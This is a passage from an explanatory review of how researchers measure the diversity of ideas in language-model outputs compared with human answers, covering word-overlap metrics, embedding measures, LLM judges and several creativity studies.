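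The judge in NoveltyBench is less accurate. Zhang and colleagues report 79% agreement with human labels in the main text of their paper and 71% in an appendix, on a test of 100 pairs. Suppose the judge is wrong in 20% of comparisons, at random. If a model expresses one idea in ten different ways, the judge will sometimes mistake a paraphrase for a new idea, and the expected count is 2.0 instead of 1. If a model produces ten different ideas, the judge will sometimes merge two of them, and the expected count is 5.5 instead of 10.

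The real judge must do better than this on some material, since Llama-3.2-1B scored 6.74. But Claude 3 Opus's score of 2.04 is about what a model that gives only one idea per prompt would get from such a judge, so the low scores can't show whether a model typically gives one idea or two.

Measures that compare extracted claims through embeddings can also be sensitive to wording. The students' claims contained spelling mistakes and informal phrasing, and GPT-4.1-mini had instructions to preserve the original meaning and avoid heavy summarising. Two students who made the same point could therefore have ended up with dissimilar embeddings, which would raise their rarity scores. Inoshita and colleagues haven't compared the scores with human experts' judgments. When they repeated the extraction with two other models, the claim rarity scores correlated at only 0.48 on average across the three,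 so the result depends partly on which model extracts the claims.

If people vary their phrasing more than models do, as Deng and colleagues suggest, a judge that is sensitive to wording will overestimate the variety of human answers more than that of model answers.

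## Tests on pairs and sets whose ideas are known

Researchers can test how far a measure confuses wording with ideas by running it on texts whose ideas they already know. For example, a good measure must score five different answers higher than five paraphrases of one answer. Word-counting measures are the easiest to test this way, and many studies still use them because they are simple to compute.

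### Counting repeated words

Most word-based measures work with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "A door" is a 2-gram, or bigram, and "prop a door" is a trigram. The distinct-n score is the share of n-grams in a set that differ from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Distinct-2 rates the two doorstop answers for the brick as more varied than a pair with different uses, as the Jaccard distance did. A ("Use it to prop a door open") and B ("A weight that stops a door from closing") have 13 bigrams between them, 12 of them distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.92. A and C ("Use it to break a window open") have 12 bigrams, 10 of them distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.83.

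Self-BLEU compares each text with the rest of the set. Zhu and colleagues introduced it in *Texygen* (2018), a platform for comparing text generators. It adapts BLEU, a score that measures how much of a machine translation also appears in a human one:

Self-BLEU = (1/m) × Σ BLEU(text i, the other texts)

Here m is the number of texts. BLEU-3 is the geometric mean of the shares of a text's words, bigrams and trigrams that also occur in the comparison texts, with a penalty for texts that are too short. C shares 5 of its 7 words, 2 of its 6 bigrams and 1 of its 5 trigrams with A, so the Self-BLEU of the pair is the cube root of 5/7 × 2/6 × 1/5, or 0.36. A and B share no trigram, so their Self-BLEU is 0. A lower Self-BLEU means more variety, so the doorstops are the more varied pair by this measure too.

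The choice of n, the maximum n-gram length, can change how systems rank on Self-BLEU. In Zhu and colleagues' results, LeakGAN was more repetitive than TextGAN with n-grams of up to two words (0.966 against 0.942), less repetitive with up to three (0.913 against 0.931), and more repetitive again with up to four (0.848 against 0.804). Self-BLEU is also slow on large collections because its running time grows with the square of the number of texts (*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, 2021).

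### How length distorts the scores

The type-token ratio applies the distinct-1 score to a single text. It divides the number of different words, D, by the total number of words, T. Every additional word raises T, but only a new word raises D, so the ratio tends to fall as a text grows.

Suppose a program draws words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 equally common words. On average, 100 draws produce 95 different words, 1,000 draws produce 632, and 5,000 draws produce 993. The type-token ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.63 to 0.20, although the program is the same each time.

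*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) and *Combining keyphrase extraction and lexical diversity to characterize ideas in publication titles* (2022) describe several corrections:

| Measure | Calculation | A richer vocabulary gives |
|---|---|---|
| Root type-token ratio | D / √T | a higher score |
| Maas index | (log T − log D) / (log T)² | a lower score |
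| Moving-average type-token ratio | The average ratio over all windows of a fixed length, such as 50 words | a higher score |
| MTLD | The average number of words before the ratio falls below a set threshold | a higher score |

For the random program, the root ratio is 9.5 at 100 words, 20.0 at 1,000 and 14.0 at 5,000, so it still depends on length. But the moving average stays at about 0.98 because every window has the same number of words.

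Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction for whole sets of responses. They divide the number of different words by the number that random draws from a vocabulary of W words would produce:

adjusted score = D / (W × (1 − (1 − 1/W)^T))

The random program would average 1 on this score at every length. Liu and colleagues compared the scores of ten dialogue systems with human ratings of their diversity. On everyday conversations, the correction raised the correlation from 0.67 to 0.70 and the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.62. Ten systems are too few to show that the gain is reliable. The correction also assumes that all words are equally common, and on Twitter data the adjusted score still fell for longer texts.

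Length can even reverse a comparison between people and models. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues (2025) compressed collections of texts with a standard file-compression program and treated a higher compression ratio as a sign of more repetition. News articles by journalists averaged 452 words, and six models' summaries of them averaged 55 to 133. The articles had a ratio of 2.62, higher than that of the summaries by five of the six models. When Shaib and colleagues cut each article and its summaries to the length of the shortest of them, the articles' ratio fell to 2.27, below that of all six models, though only 0.02 below GPT-4's. Cutting the texts also discards any repetition near the end of the longer ones.

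### A rich vocabulary in every essay

Even a measure that handles text length well may have nothing to do with ideas. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, collected 240 essays from people and 120 from four versions of ChatGPT on whether broad knowledge is better than specialised knowledge. Counting all forms of a word as one, the people's essays averaged about 38 different words per 50-word window, and the ChatGPT versions averaged between 41 and 45, with the newer versions highest. A classifier using four length-independent measures of vocabulary correctly identified the source of 97% of the essays it had not seen in training.

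Kendro and colleagues calculated all of these measures within one essay at a time. Like originality ratings of single answers, the measures cannot detect when 30 essays all make the same argument. The study therefore doesn't conflict with Inoshita and colleagues' finding that models' essays make more common claims than students' essays do, since a writer with a large vocabulary can make the usual argument in unusual words.

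### Five answers, or one answer five times

Tevet and Berant built sets with a known difference in ideas:

1. An online worker read a prompt, which was the start of a story, a comment from the website Reddit or three words to complete. The worker wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure.
2. The same worker chose one of the five and rephrased it five times, keeping the content and changing the form.
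3. Ten other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5.

The researchers collected 200 sets for each kind of prompt, half of each type. They calculated how well each measure's scores correlated with the true type, and what share of the sets the best possible cut-off would classify correctly (in brackets):

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
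| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 (77%) | 0.34 (67%) | 0.33 (68%) |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 (90%) | 0.59 (79%) | 0.68 (81%) |
| Human ratings | 0.85 (95%) | 0.63 (81%) | 0.78 (89%) |

The correlations understate how well the measures separate the two types of set. They are rank correlations between a score and a label with only two values, so even a measure that separates the types perfectly reaches only 0.87 if no two sets have the same score. The human ratings of story endings are close to that limit. For replies to comments, people judged 81% of the sets correctly, barely more than embeddings did.

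Word-based measures did better when Tevet and Berant varied a model's sampling temperature instead. Distinct n-grams correlated with temperature at 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. So a measure can correlate strongly with a setting researchers use to increase diversity and still be poor at detecting different ideas.

In pilot studies, human raters gave low diversity ratings to sets of responses that were varied but badly written. Tevet and Berant therefore had raters judge the quality of one response first, and then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity.

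They later collected about 6,000 sets and picked out 3,000 for which distinct n-grams had no correlation with the true type. On replies to comments in this harder group, human ratings reached a correlation of 0.7 and the best automatic measure 0.6. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reuses these sets to test a newer measure, based on how unlikely each response is under a language model that has the others in its context. It also warns of a confound in how the workers constructed the sets. One possible problem is that the worker chose which response to paraphrase. If people tend to choose short or simple responses, a measure could tell the two types apart without detecting any difference in ideas.

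### Shuffled sentences

A measure also needs to work on bad writing. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala tested 12 measures on a task where a model writes a sentence using a few given words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple". They had three models write four sentences for each group of words. Then they replaced some sentences with paraphrases of others, which lowers the number of ideas, or damaged the sentences in various ways.

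One of the better measures was the Vendi Score, which is an effective number of ideas that needs no sorting into groups:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the texts, divided by the number of texts. For two texts with similarity s, they are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 1 for two identical texts, 2 for two texts with a similarity of 0, and 1.38 for two texts with a similarity of 0.8, which gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1.

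The average scores for sentences from GPT-4-turbo were as follows. The researchers subtracted Self-BLEU from its maximum, so a higher number means more diversity in every column:

| Set of four sentences | Self-BLEU-3, reversed | Distinct-4 | Vendi Score (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate sentences | 79.5 | 93.0 | 2.01 |
| Three sentences and one paraphrase | 73.4 | 90.6 | 1.76 |
| Two sentences, each with a paraphrase | 64.2 | 90.9 | 1.60 |
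| Two sentences, one with two paraphrases | 63.3 | 89.9 | 1.55 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 81.0 | 90.3 | 2.63 |
| Nouns and pronouns in random order | 89.1 | 98.1 | 2.09 |
| All words in random order | 96.8 | 99.9 | 2.04 |

Paraphrases lowered all three scores, apart from one small rise in distinct-4. But the word-based measures were highest for sentences with all the words in random order, because shuffling breaks up shared phrases without adding ideas. The Vendi Score hardly changed when the words were shuffled, but it rose by a third for grammatical nonsense, so embeddings do not solve the problem entirely. The comparison supports measuring quality alongside diversity, as NoveltyBench does with its utility score.

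Zhang, Peng and Bollegala also had GPT-4o rate the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, and then checked how often each measure matched the ratings on which set in a pair was more diverse. They had first asked GPT-4o to choose the more diverse set, but it chose the second one 87% of the time, whichever set that was. The ratings matched the choices of five trained people on 80.6% of 70 pairs. The people agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.45).

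Self-BLEU-3 agreed with GPT-4o on which set was more diverse in 48% to 53% of cases, depending on which model had written the sentences, and the Vendi Score agreed in 73% to 81%. For GPT-4-turbo's sentences, Self-BLEU-3's agreement was 48% overall, 74% on well-written sets and 28% on damaged ones. The low agreement on damaged sets is partly because the researchers had told GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diverse. On a different task, in which models explained why a statement such as "A shark interviews a fish" makes no sense, Self-BLEU-3 did as well as the embedding measures, at about 77%.

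### Two ways to solve one problem

Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version of this test on mathematics, where even two correct solutions to one problem can look much alike. They define approach-level diversity as variation in strategy among correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions take different approaches if they differ in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
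- the definitions and structures, such as an explicit formula for a sequence or a rule that gives each term from the one before
- the point of view, such as treating lines as geometric objects or as vectors

Differences in notation, the order of steps, the level of detail or the checking of the answer do not count.

One of the problems asks for the length of CD in a triangle with AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, where CD bisects the angle at C. The answer is 4√10. Six correct solutions by a single model all start by using the angle bisector theorem to divide AB into segments of 5 and 4. Four then apply the formula for the length of an angle bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines.

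These solutions show two confounds. The first is shared setup, which makes different approaches look alike. All the solutions repeat the same side lengths, theorem and final answer. The opening step is unnecessary in the four that use the formula, which requires only the three sides. Lee and colleagues measure shared setup by finding the fraction of correct solutions that contain each word in a solution, then averaging these fractions over the whole solution. If half of a solution's words appear in all ten solutions to a problem and the other half appear only in that solution, the result is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

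Paraphrase, by contrast, makes a single approach look like several. One of the four formula solutions explains at length why the triangle is right-angled, and another restates the problem in bullet points. A measure that compares words or layout may place these two further apart than the two solutions that use different theorems.

To obtain known answers, the researchers had three models solve problems repeatedly and kept only solutions with correct reasoning and a correct result. They sorted these by approach and selected problems that offered two pairs with the same approach and two with different approaches. Seventeen graduate students then labelled the 80 pairs without seeing the researchers' labels. Agreement was 80% overall, 91% for algebra, and 67% for both geometry and counting problems. So even within school mathematics, the boundaries between approaches are much clearer in some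 topics than in others.

### One approach against two, three against four

Eighty labelled pairs are too few to test measures on whole sets, so Lee and colleagues had a language model judge, GPT-5.2, sort many more solutions into approaches. Their concordance test works like this:

1. A model solves a problem 32 times, and the judge sorts the correct solutions by approach.
2. A program draws two sets of equal size from these solutions, usually four in each. One set covers t approaches and the other covers t + 1.
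3. The measure under test scores both sets. It succeeds if it gives the set with more approaches the higher score.
4. The program repeats this with 500 pairs of sets per problem. Concordance is the share of successes, and guessing would produce 50%.

The measures included Self-BLEU, bigram overlap, cosine distance between embeddings and the share of different equations. They distinguished one approach from two reasonably well, but were much weaker at distinguishing two from three or three from four. Cosine distance remained weak with four embedding models, and the pattern was the same on harder competition problems. A method in which a language model first summarises each step of a solution did no better than bigram overlap.

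Part of the decline is arithmetic. Most of these measures average over pairs of solutions, and a set of four has six pairs. If all four solutions take the same approach, no pairs differ in approach. With two solutions for each of two approaches, four pairs differ. With three approaches, five pairs differ, and with four approaches, all six do. Going from one approach to two therefore adds four differing pairs, while each later step adds only one. A measure with the same random error at every step will make more mistakes at the later ones.

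Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the distances themselves because the measures were also unreliable on single pairs, which involve no averaging. Both explanations can be true, since averaging adds to the problems of a measure that is already unreliable on single pairs. Counting groups, as a judge does, avoids the averaging problem because every new approach raises the count by one.

Embeddings clearly beat Self-BLEU, a measure of word overlap, in the study of commonsense sentences. But for single pairs of maths solutions in the other study, cosine distance between embeddings was the weakest measure, and bigram overlap was the best for two of the three models. A likely reason is that two solutions to the same problem share a subject, so their embeddings are close even when the approaches differ, whereas a phrase such as "Stewart's theorem" identifies the approach.

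### Where the judge and the people differ

The concordance test depends on the judge's accuracy, because the judge supplied the labels. In early trials, the judge split solutions too finely, separating them by notation or formatting. The researchers then listed such differences in the prompt as ones to ignore, and told the judge to merge groups in uncertain cases. They refined the prompt on separate examples and saved the 80 pairs for the final check.

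In that check, GPT-5.2 matched the human label on 85% of pairs, and on 62 of the 64 pairs (96.9%) that all the annotators had labelled alike. Both figures almost certainly come from the same set of 80 pairs. The reported agreement is 80%, and 64 is 80% of 80. The rates of 91% and 67% also fit, because 40 of 44 algebra pairs and 24 of 36 others would give those rates and add up to 64.

GPT-5.2, the judge, matched the final label on 68 of the 80 pairs (85%). Two of its 12 errors were on undisputed pairs and the other ten were on the 16 disputed pairs, so it matched only 6 of the disputed ones. Coin flips would match 6 or fewer 23% of the time, so there is no evidence that the judge can settle cases on which people disagree.

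Lee and colleagues also tested a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which had the same overall match of 85%. It was right on 57 of the 64 undisputed pairs (89.1%) and 11 of the 16 disputed ones. It did worse than the first judge on the undisputed pairs and better on the disputed ones, but with only 16 disputed pairs, that apparent advantage may be chance.

The ten errors on disputed pairs are less serious than the two on undisputed pairs, because the correct label is uncertain when annotators disagree. But they matter if disputed pairs are more common elsewhere. If half of all pairs were disputed instead of a fifth, and the judge did as well on each kind as it did here, it would match the human label on 67% of pairs (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.375). The proportion of disputed pairs could well be higher in ordinary use, since the researchers chose problems in which they could find both same-approach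 and different-approach pairs themselves.

Unclear cases also affect comparisons between models. If the judge usually merges doubtful pairs, as its prompt instructs, it will count too few approaches for every model. The ranking stays the same if the models have similar shares of doubtful pairs, but the undercount would be larger for a model that often writes hybrid solutions. This applies to the training experiments in which Lee and colleagues used the judge to count approaches.

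### From maths to stories and product ideas

A known-answer test can rule out a measure. If Self-BLEU rates shuffled words as more diverse than four sensible sentences, readers can't interpret a high Self-BLEU diversity score without also checking the writing. Passing the test shows only that the measure works on texts like those in the test.

Diversity of ideas is easier to measure in maths than in stories. Researchers can discard wrong solutions, so quality doesn't interfere with judgments of diversity. A solution usually has one main strategy, which often has a name, such as Stewart's theorem. A story contains many ideas, and the people who judged plot segments for Xu and colleagues agreed only moderately. A judge of maths solutions can be trained or prompted to ignore notation, but there is no corresponding rule for whether a new setting makes a new story.

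Math problems and product ideas also differ in how many distinct ideas a measure has to count. Lee and colleagues kept only problems with at least three workable approaches, which made up 33% of a standard collection of competition problems and 0.7% of a collection of school word problems. Their hardest comparison was three approaches against four. The fitness product ideas from people in Deng and colleagues' study were far more varied, so a measure for product ideas has to distinguish between much larger numbers of ideas.

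To measure the variety of stories or products, researchers need sets of them in which the number of distinct ideas is known. Tevet and Berant's procedure would work for products. People could write ten different proposals and then reword one of them ten times, and a measure would have to separate the two sets. For everyday chatbot answers, where the number of ideas is harder to fix in advance, researchers can instead ask people how similar two answers are.

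These tests are directly relevant to within-model repetition, because a model that returns to the same idea in five separate runs produces five paraphrases of one answer. They are less informative about cross-model similarity, because Lee and colleagues formed each pair from one model's solutions, and Zhang, Peng and Bollegala had each model paraphrase its own sentences. Two models may differ more in style than two runs of the same model do, which could hide a shared idea. To test for this, one model could write a set of ideas and a second model could rewrite them in its own style. A measure of cross-model similarity should then score the two sets as containing the same ideas.

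## People and models given the same creative task

A diversity score for a model's answers is hard to interpret without a score for people who did the same task. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gave five models short design briefs, such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online. The average cosine distance among a model's ideas ranged from 0.403 to 0.482. Whether that is narrow depends on how far apart people's ideas would be with the same briefs and the same embedding model. Neither *IDEAFix* nor the Hivemind study by Jiang and colleagues includes human answers. The studies below do, though the people and the models did not always get quite the same instructions.

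### Seven models and 102 people

For *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, published in a journal in 2026, Wenger and Kenett recruited 114 people online and excluded 12 who finished in under five minutes or failed attention checks. They also tested 22 language models, but the main comparison uses only seven, each from a different developer, so that a shared lineage could not explain any similarity.

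The people and models took the same three tests. In the Alternate Uses Task, they had to list up to ten uses each for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. In the Divergent Association Task, they had to list ten unrelated nouns. In Forward Flow, they had to start from a word such as "candle" and write a chain of about 20 words, each the next one that came to mind. The Forward Flow score is the average distance between each word and all the words before it.

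To compare lists, Wenger and Kenett removed filler words and joined each participant's answers to a prompt into a single string. An embedding model turned each string into one embedding, and they computed the cosine distance between every two people and between every two models. The averages were:

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Pairwise distance, models | Pairwise distance, people |
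|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

On the Alternate Uses Task, people and models were almost equally original, but the models' lists were 38% closer to one another than people's were. All these model distances are between lists from different models, so they don't measure how much each model repeats itself. Coming from the same developer made little difference. In a separate test with ten objects, the average distance was 0.441 among five Llama models and 0.445 among the unrelated models.

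The published p-values, as low as 10⁻⁸⁰, overstate how certain the result is. Seven models make only 21 pairs per object, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. Still, the gap is large on all three tests, at 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations.

### Controlling for the form of the answers

Models' answers might seem alike only because they are phrased alike. Wenger and Kenett first prompted the models for "short sentences or phrases" in the Alternate Uses Task, and the answers were longer than people's. They rewrote the prompt twice, until the models gave about the same share of one-word answers as people. The models' pairwise distance rose only from 0.427 to 0.459.

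They then dropped every answer longer than one word. The distances became 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap of 0.14 instead of 0.28. A one-word use such as "doorstop" leaves almost no room for habits of phrasing, so the remaining gap is probably a difference in ideas. The half that disappeared may reflect phrasing, but dropping answers also shortens the lists, and short lists overlap less. If two participants each draw ten uses at random from the same 20, they share five on average, or half of each list. If they each draw four, they share 0.8, or a fifth. This effect could also exaggerate the main result if people stopped before ten uses more often than the models did.

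The models' lists also had many more words in common than people's lists did. Wenger and Kenett give this as a partial explanation of the embedding result, so a simple word count would pick up some of the convergence. The convergence is still more than superficial, since two lists that both contain "doorstop" share the word because they share the idea. On a task with such short answers, diversity of wording and diversity of ideas are nearly the same.

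There was one mismatch in the instructions. People had to write down "creative uses", while the prompt for the models said only "uses". Wenger and Kenett did vary the system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request:

| System prompt | Pairwise distance |
|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 0.459 |
| Asks for imaginative answers | 0.503 |
| Asks for imaginative answers and promises $200 for the top score | 0.576 |
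| Asks for bland, unoriginal answers | 0.492 |
| People | 0.738 |

The most demanding prompt closed about 40% of the gap. Asking for bland answers also produced slightly more varied lists than the default prompt, so a change in this score does not necessarily reflect an attempt to produce more original answers.

### A hundred runs of one model

Running a model only once can also misplace it relative to people. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave the Divergent Association Task to 14 models, 100 times each, and converted the scores to percentiles among 8,907 people. Llama 3.3 averaged the 82nd percentile and a small DeepSeek model the 23rd. Llama 3.3 beat the median person in all 100 runs, but GPT-4o did so in 33, so a single run could easily have put GPT-4o on either side of the median.

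The wording of the prompt also mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged the 78th percentile when the prompt named the test and the 49th when it gave the same rules without the name. A comparison between people and models therefore depends on wording that would probably make little difference to most people, who have never heard of the test.

On the Alternate Uses Task, the models were closer together, averaging between the 66th and 78th percentiles. Only 3 of 1,061 scores reached the top 10% of people, and Haase and colleagues suggest this may be why writing with AI help tends to look alike. But 14 models writing up to 100 uses at a time would have produced far more than 1,061 answers, so each score must summarise a list. An average over many uses is rarely extreme, even if some of the uses are excellent.

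A model's scores on the Divergent Association Task can vary a lot even if it lists mostly the same ideas each time. According to *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, GPT-4-turbo put the word "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists for the task. Replacing one of the seven scored words changes six of the 21 distances between words. If each of those rises by 0.2, the score rises by 100 × 6 × 0.2 / 21 = 5.7 points. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores across its runs was only 2.9 points, so lists with six of seven words in common could produce all of the variation that Haase and colleagues observed. Comparing the lists would show whether they did.

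### Ninety-nine people and ninety-nine sessions

Deng and colleagues compared the ideas themselves across separate sessions of one model. They recruited 121 people and excluded 22 who had spent more than a tenth of their time on other screens. The remaining 99 each typed in ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time, with their earlier ideas in view. GPT-4o did the same in 99 sessions, with one request per idea.

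Each idea was labelled with one of nine fitness goals, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms, giving 9 × 9 × 10 = 810 possible combinations. A portable dumbbell set for travellers, for example, was labelled as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. People's 990 ideas covered 208 of the combinations, and GPT-4o's ideas covered 89.

Deng and colleagues chose labels over embeddings because of pairs like the two fruit suggestions (cosine similarity 0.37) and the smart kettlebell and smart jump rope (0.71). An annotator would probably give both fruit suggestions the same three labels. The two smart products would share a product form but differ in goal, with strength for the kettlebell and cardio for the jump rope.

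People and GPT-4o differ almost entirely in how much their lists vary from one session to the next. For both, each later idea added about 1.02 new categories, so a typical list of ten ideas covered about 12 categories (3 from the first idea, plus 9 × 1.02). But GPT-4o's lists covered much the same 12 or so categories across sessions, starting with the first idea. Deng and colleagues treat this shared starting point as a separate problem from fixation, their name for the way early ideas constrain later ones.

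### Personas and step-by-step prompts

Deng and colleagues gave each session a persona, a description of someone whose perspective the model should take, to vary the starting points. One set had 99 well-known figures from the fitness business, such as the founders of Peloton and Fitbit. The other had 99 people picked at random from a public collection of invented people, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and a hospice nurse supervisor. Deng and colleagues expected the ordinary people to work better, contrary to earlier advice that favoured famous creative people. They reasoned that texts often mention the founders together, so a model may place them close to one another.

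GPT-4o's first ideas were more varied with ordinary personas than with founder personas. In groups of ten sessions, they covered 14.05 categories with ordinary personas, 12.32 with founders and 8.71 without a persona, while people's first ideas covered 14.29. With ordinary personas, though, each later idea added only 0.875 new categories, because the persona stays in the text the model responds to and steers every idea in the list.

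Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model work through a task in steps, was the remedy for fixation. The model first listed ten short titles, then revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then wrote out the ideas. With these steps it added 1.354 new categories per idea. People who followed a similar procedure added 1.035, no more than people without it. The table gives the number of category combinations in each condition for three models, with up to 990 ideas per condition:

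| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | gpt-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona or steps | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Steps only | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Fitness founders | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas and steps | 264 | 274 | 263 |
| People | 208 | 208 | 208 |

The order is nearly the same in all three columns, and the two newer models started from lower counts than GPT-4o. The advantage of ordinary personas over founders was smaller for gpt-5.6-sol than for GPT-4o, and it disappeared on first ideas. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the steps made first ideas less varied (7.11 categories instead of 9.14) but whole lists more varied. Perhaps the most obvious way to make a fitness idea "bolder" is the same in every session.

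The bottom rows call for caution because the step-by-step prompt also asked for all ten ideas at once, while the ordinary condition asked for one at a time. Deng and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by having GPT-4o revise lists it had already written one idea at a time. In samples of 83 sessions, combinations rose from 85 to 103, compared with 152 for the original step-by-step prompt. About a quarter of the gain therefore came from the instruction to revise, and the rest from writing short titles together before filling them in.

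Personas also change the comparison, because 99 sessions with 99 personas use 99 different prompts. The experiment therefore measures variety across prompts rather than across runs of the same prompt. It shows that the models can produce a far wider range of ideas than they do by default, but this doesn't help users who all type the same request.

### Who made the categories

The quality of these counts depends on the taxonomy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, wrote its own label for every idea, then condensed the labels into 21 themes. The researchers merged some themes, split others and added categories for common kinds of idea that had no theme, such as outdoor installations and products built into furniture. GPT-4o then sorted every idea, including its own, into the final 28 categories.

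Adding categories after seeing the ideas could favour one side. If people proposed most of the outdoor installations, a new category for such installations raises the human total but not the model's. Deng and colleagues explain each change but report results only for the final categories, so the paper doesn't show whether the gap was as large under the original 21.

They checked GPT-4o's labels against those of a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, not against people's. The two models gave the same label 76.9% of the time (kappa 0.70). If disagreements on the three dimensions were independent, the models would match on all three labels for only about 45% of ideas (0.769³). The totals changed less than that figure suggests. With Gemini's labels, the number of combinations rose from 208 to 224 for people and from 89 to 90 for GPT-4o. Random labelling errors would tend to add false combinations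 to a repetitive set, which would shrink the gap between people and GPT-4o. Errors that both models share are a bigger worry, and only human labels could reveal them.

The category count also has a ceiling. People's ideas covered all 28 categories, so the count could not have shown any further variety. GPT-4o looks fairly close by this count, with 23 categories, or 82% of the human total, but it reached only 43% of the human total for combinations. Even combinations merge some ideas that most people would separate. For example, a smart kettlebell and a smart barbell would probably get the same three labels.

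Another problem is that some human answers miss the task. Neither fruit suggestion, for example, is a product. Such answers add to the variety of the human set, and Deng and colleagues did not rate the quality of any ideas, so it is unclear how much of the human lead consists of usable proposals. The same problem appeared among models in NoveltyBench, where the most varied model wrote many poor answers.

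### How the measure changes the gap

Deng and colleagues argue that embeddings exaggerate the difference between people and models because they are sensitive to wording. Their main text puts the exaggeration at two to three times. Their appendix has a more mixed result. They drew 100 random groups of ten people and 100 random groups of ten sessions, and scored the same groups with five measures:

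| Measure | People | GPT-4o | Ratio | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 26.34 | 18.76 | 1.40 | 6.82 |
| Category combinations | 59.22 | 39.54 | 1.50 | 5.03 |
| Dimensions on which two ideas differ | 2.40 | 2.05 | 1.17 | 6.62 |
| Distinct concepts, from embeddings | 99.3% | 86.4% | 1.15 | 4.59 |
| Distance from the rest of the set, from embeddings | 11.53 | 7.01 | 1.64 | 16.40 |

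The standardised gap is the difference between the two averages divided by their typical standard deviation across groups. Only the last measure, which compares each idea with the average embedding of all the others, supports the claim. Its gap is 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as the gaps for the three category measures. The other embedding measure, which links any two ideas with a similarity above 0.80 and treats linked ideas as one concept, has the smallest gap in the table.

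Uniform phrasing may account for part of the 16.40, as Deng and colleagues suspect. But the number is also large because the calculation divides by the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores, which hardly changed from one group to the next (a standard deviation of 0.12, against 0.37 for people). As a plain ratio, the human lead is 1.64, not far above the 1.50 for combinations. The concept measure has the opposite problem, because people already score 99.3% in sets of 100 ideas and have almost no room to score higher. In the full sets of 990, people scored 98.8%, while GPT-4o's score fell to 47.8%.

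Whether better prompts let a model beat people also depends on the measure. Ordinary personas with steps gave GPT-4o 264 category combinations, compared with 208 for people. But on embedding distance from the rest of the set, people scored 11.6, the best model result was 11.3, and the same GPT-4o ideas scored 10.1. So the headline finding that models can exceed human diversity holds for the category counts but not for this embedding measure. If people's varied phrasing inflates their embedding score, the categories are the better guide. If 28 categories are too coarse for what people proposed, the category counts understate human diversity. The obvious way to find out would be to have people judge whether pairs of these ideas are the same.

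Counting categories within a single list can even make a model look more diverse than people. In *The paradox of creativity in generative AI*, people and ChatGPT worked on the Egg Task, a design problem about keeping a dropped egg from breaking. ChatGPT gave more ideas than people did and covered more of the ten solution categories, as longer lists usually do.

### The brainstorming dispute

A disagreement about ChatGPT and brainstorming came entirely from the choice of measure. In 2024 Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung reported six experiments in which people thought of gifts, designed toys or found new uses for household items. Some had ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), some could search the web, and some had no help. Each person submitted one idea, and outside raters scored it for originality and appropriateness. Ideas from the ChatGPT group were rated 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations higher.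 Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reanalyzed the original data and got the same results.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, took the same ideas and measured how varied each group's set was. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, they used an embedding tool from Google and found the ChatGPT sets significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. In one experiment, people had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94% of the ChatGPT group's ideas overlapped with others and that nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Every idea from the group without help was unique. The shared name is evidence of overlap that doesn't depend on an embedding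 threshold, which can be set too low or too high.

Lee and Chung could not have detected this overlap from their ratings, because the raters scored each idea separately. Both conclusions are correct. Someone who needs one decent gift idea is better off with ChatGPT, but a company collecting ideas from 50 employees who use it may end up with far fewer than 50 distinct ideas.

Knowledge at Wharton also reports that the researchers think part of the overlap came from participants typing similar prompts. The replication suggests that people added little of their own. In the ChatGPT condition, Prochazka and colleagues found no significant relation between how long people took and how creative their ideas were (a correlation of −0.08). Lee and Chung had also found that ideas people edited and ideas they left alone got similar ratings. If many participants passed on what the chatbot wrote, their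 ideas were close to the output of separate runs of one model with almost the same prompt, the setup in which Deng and colleagues found the least variety.

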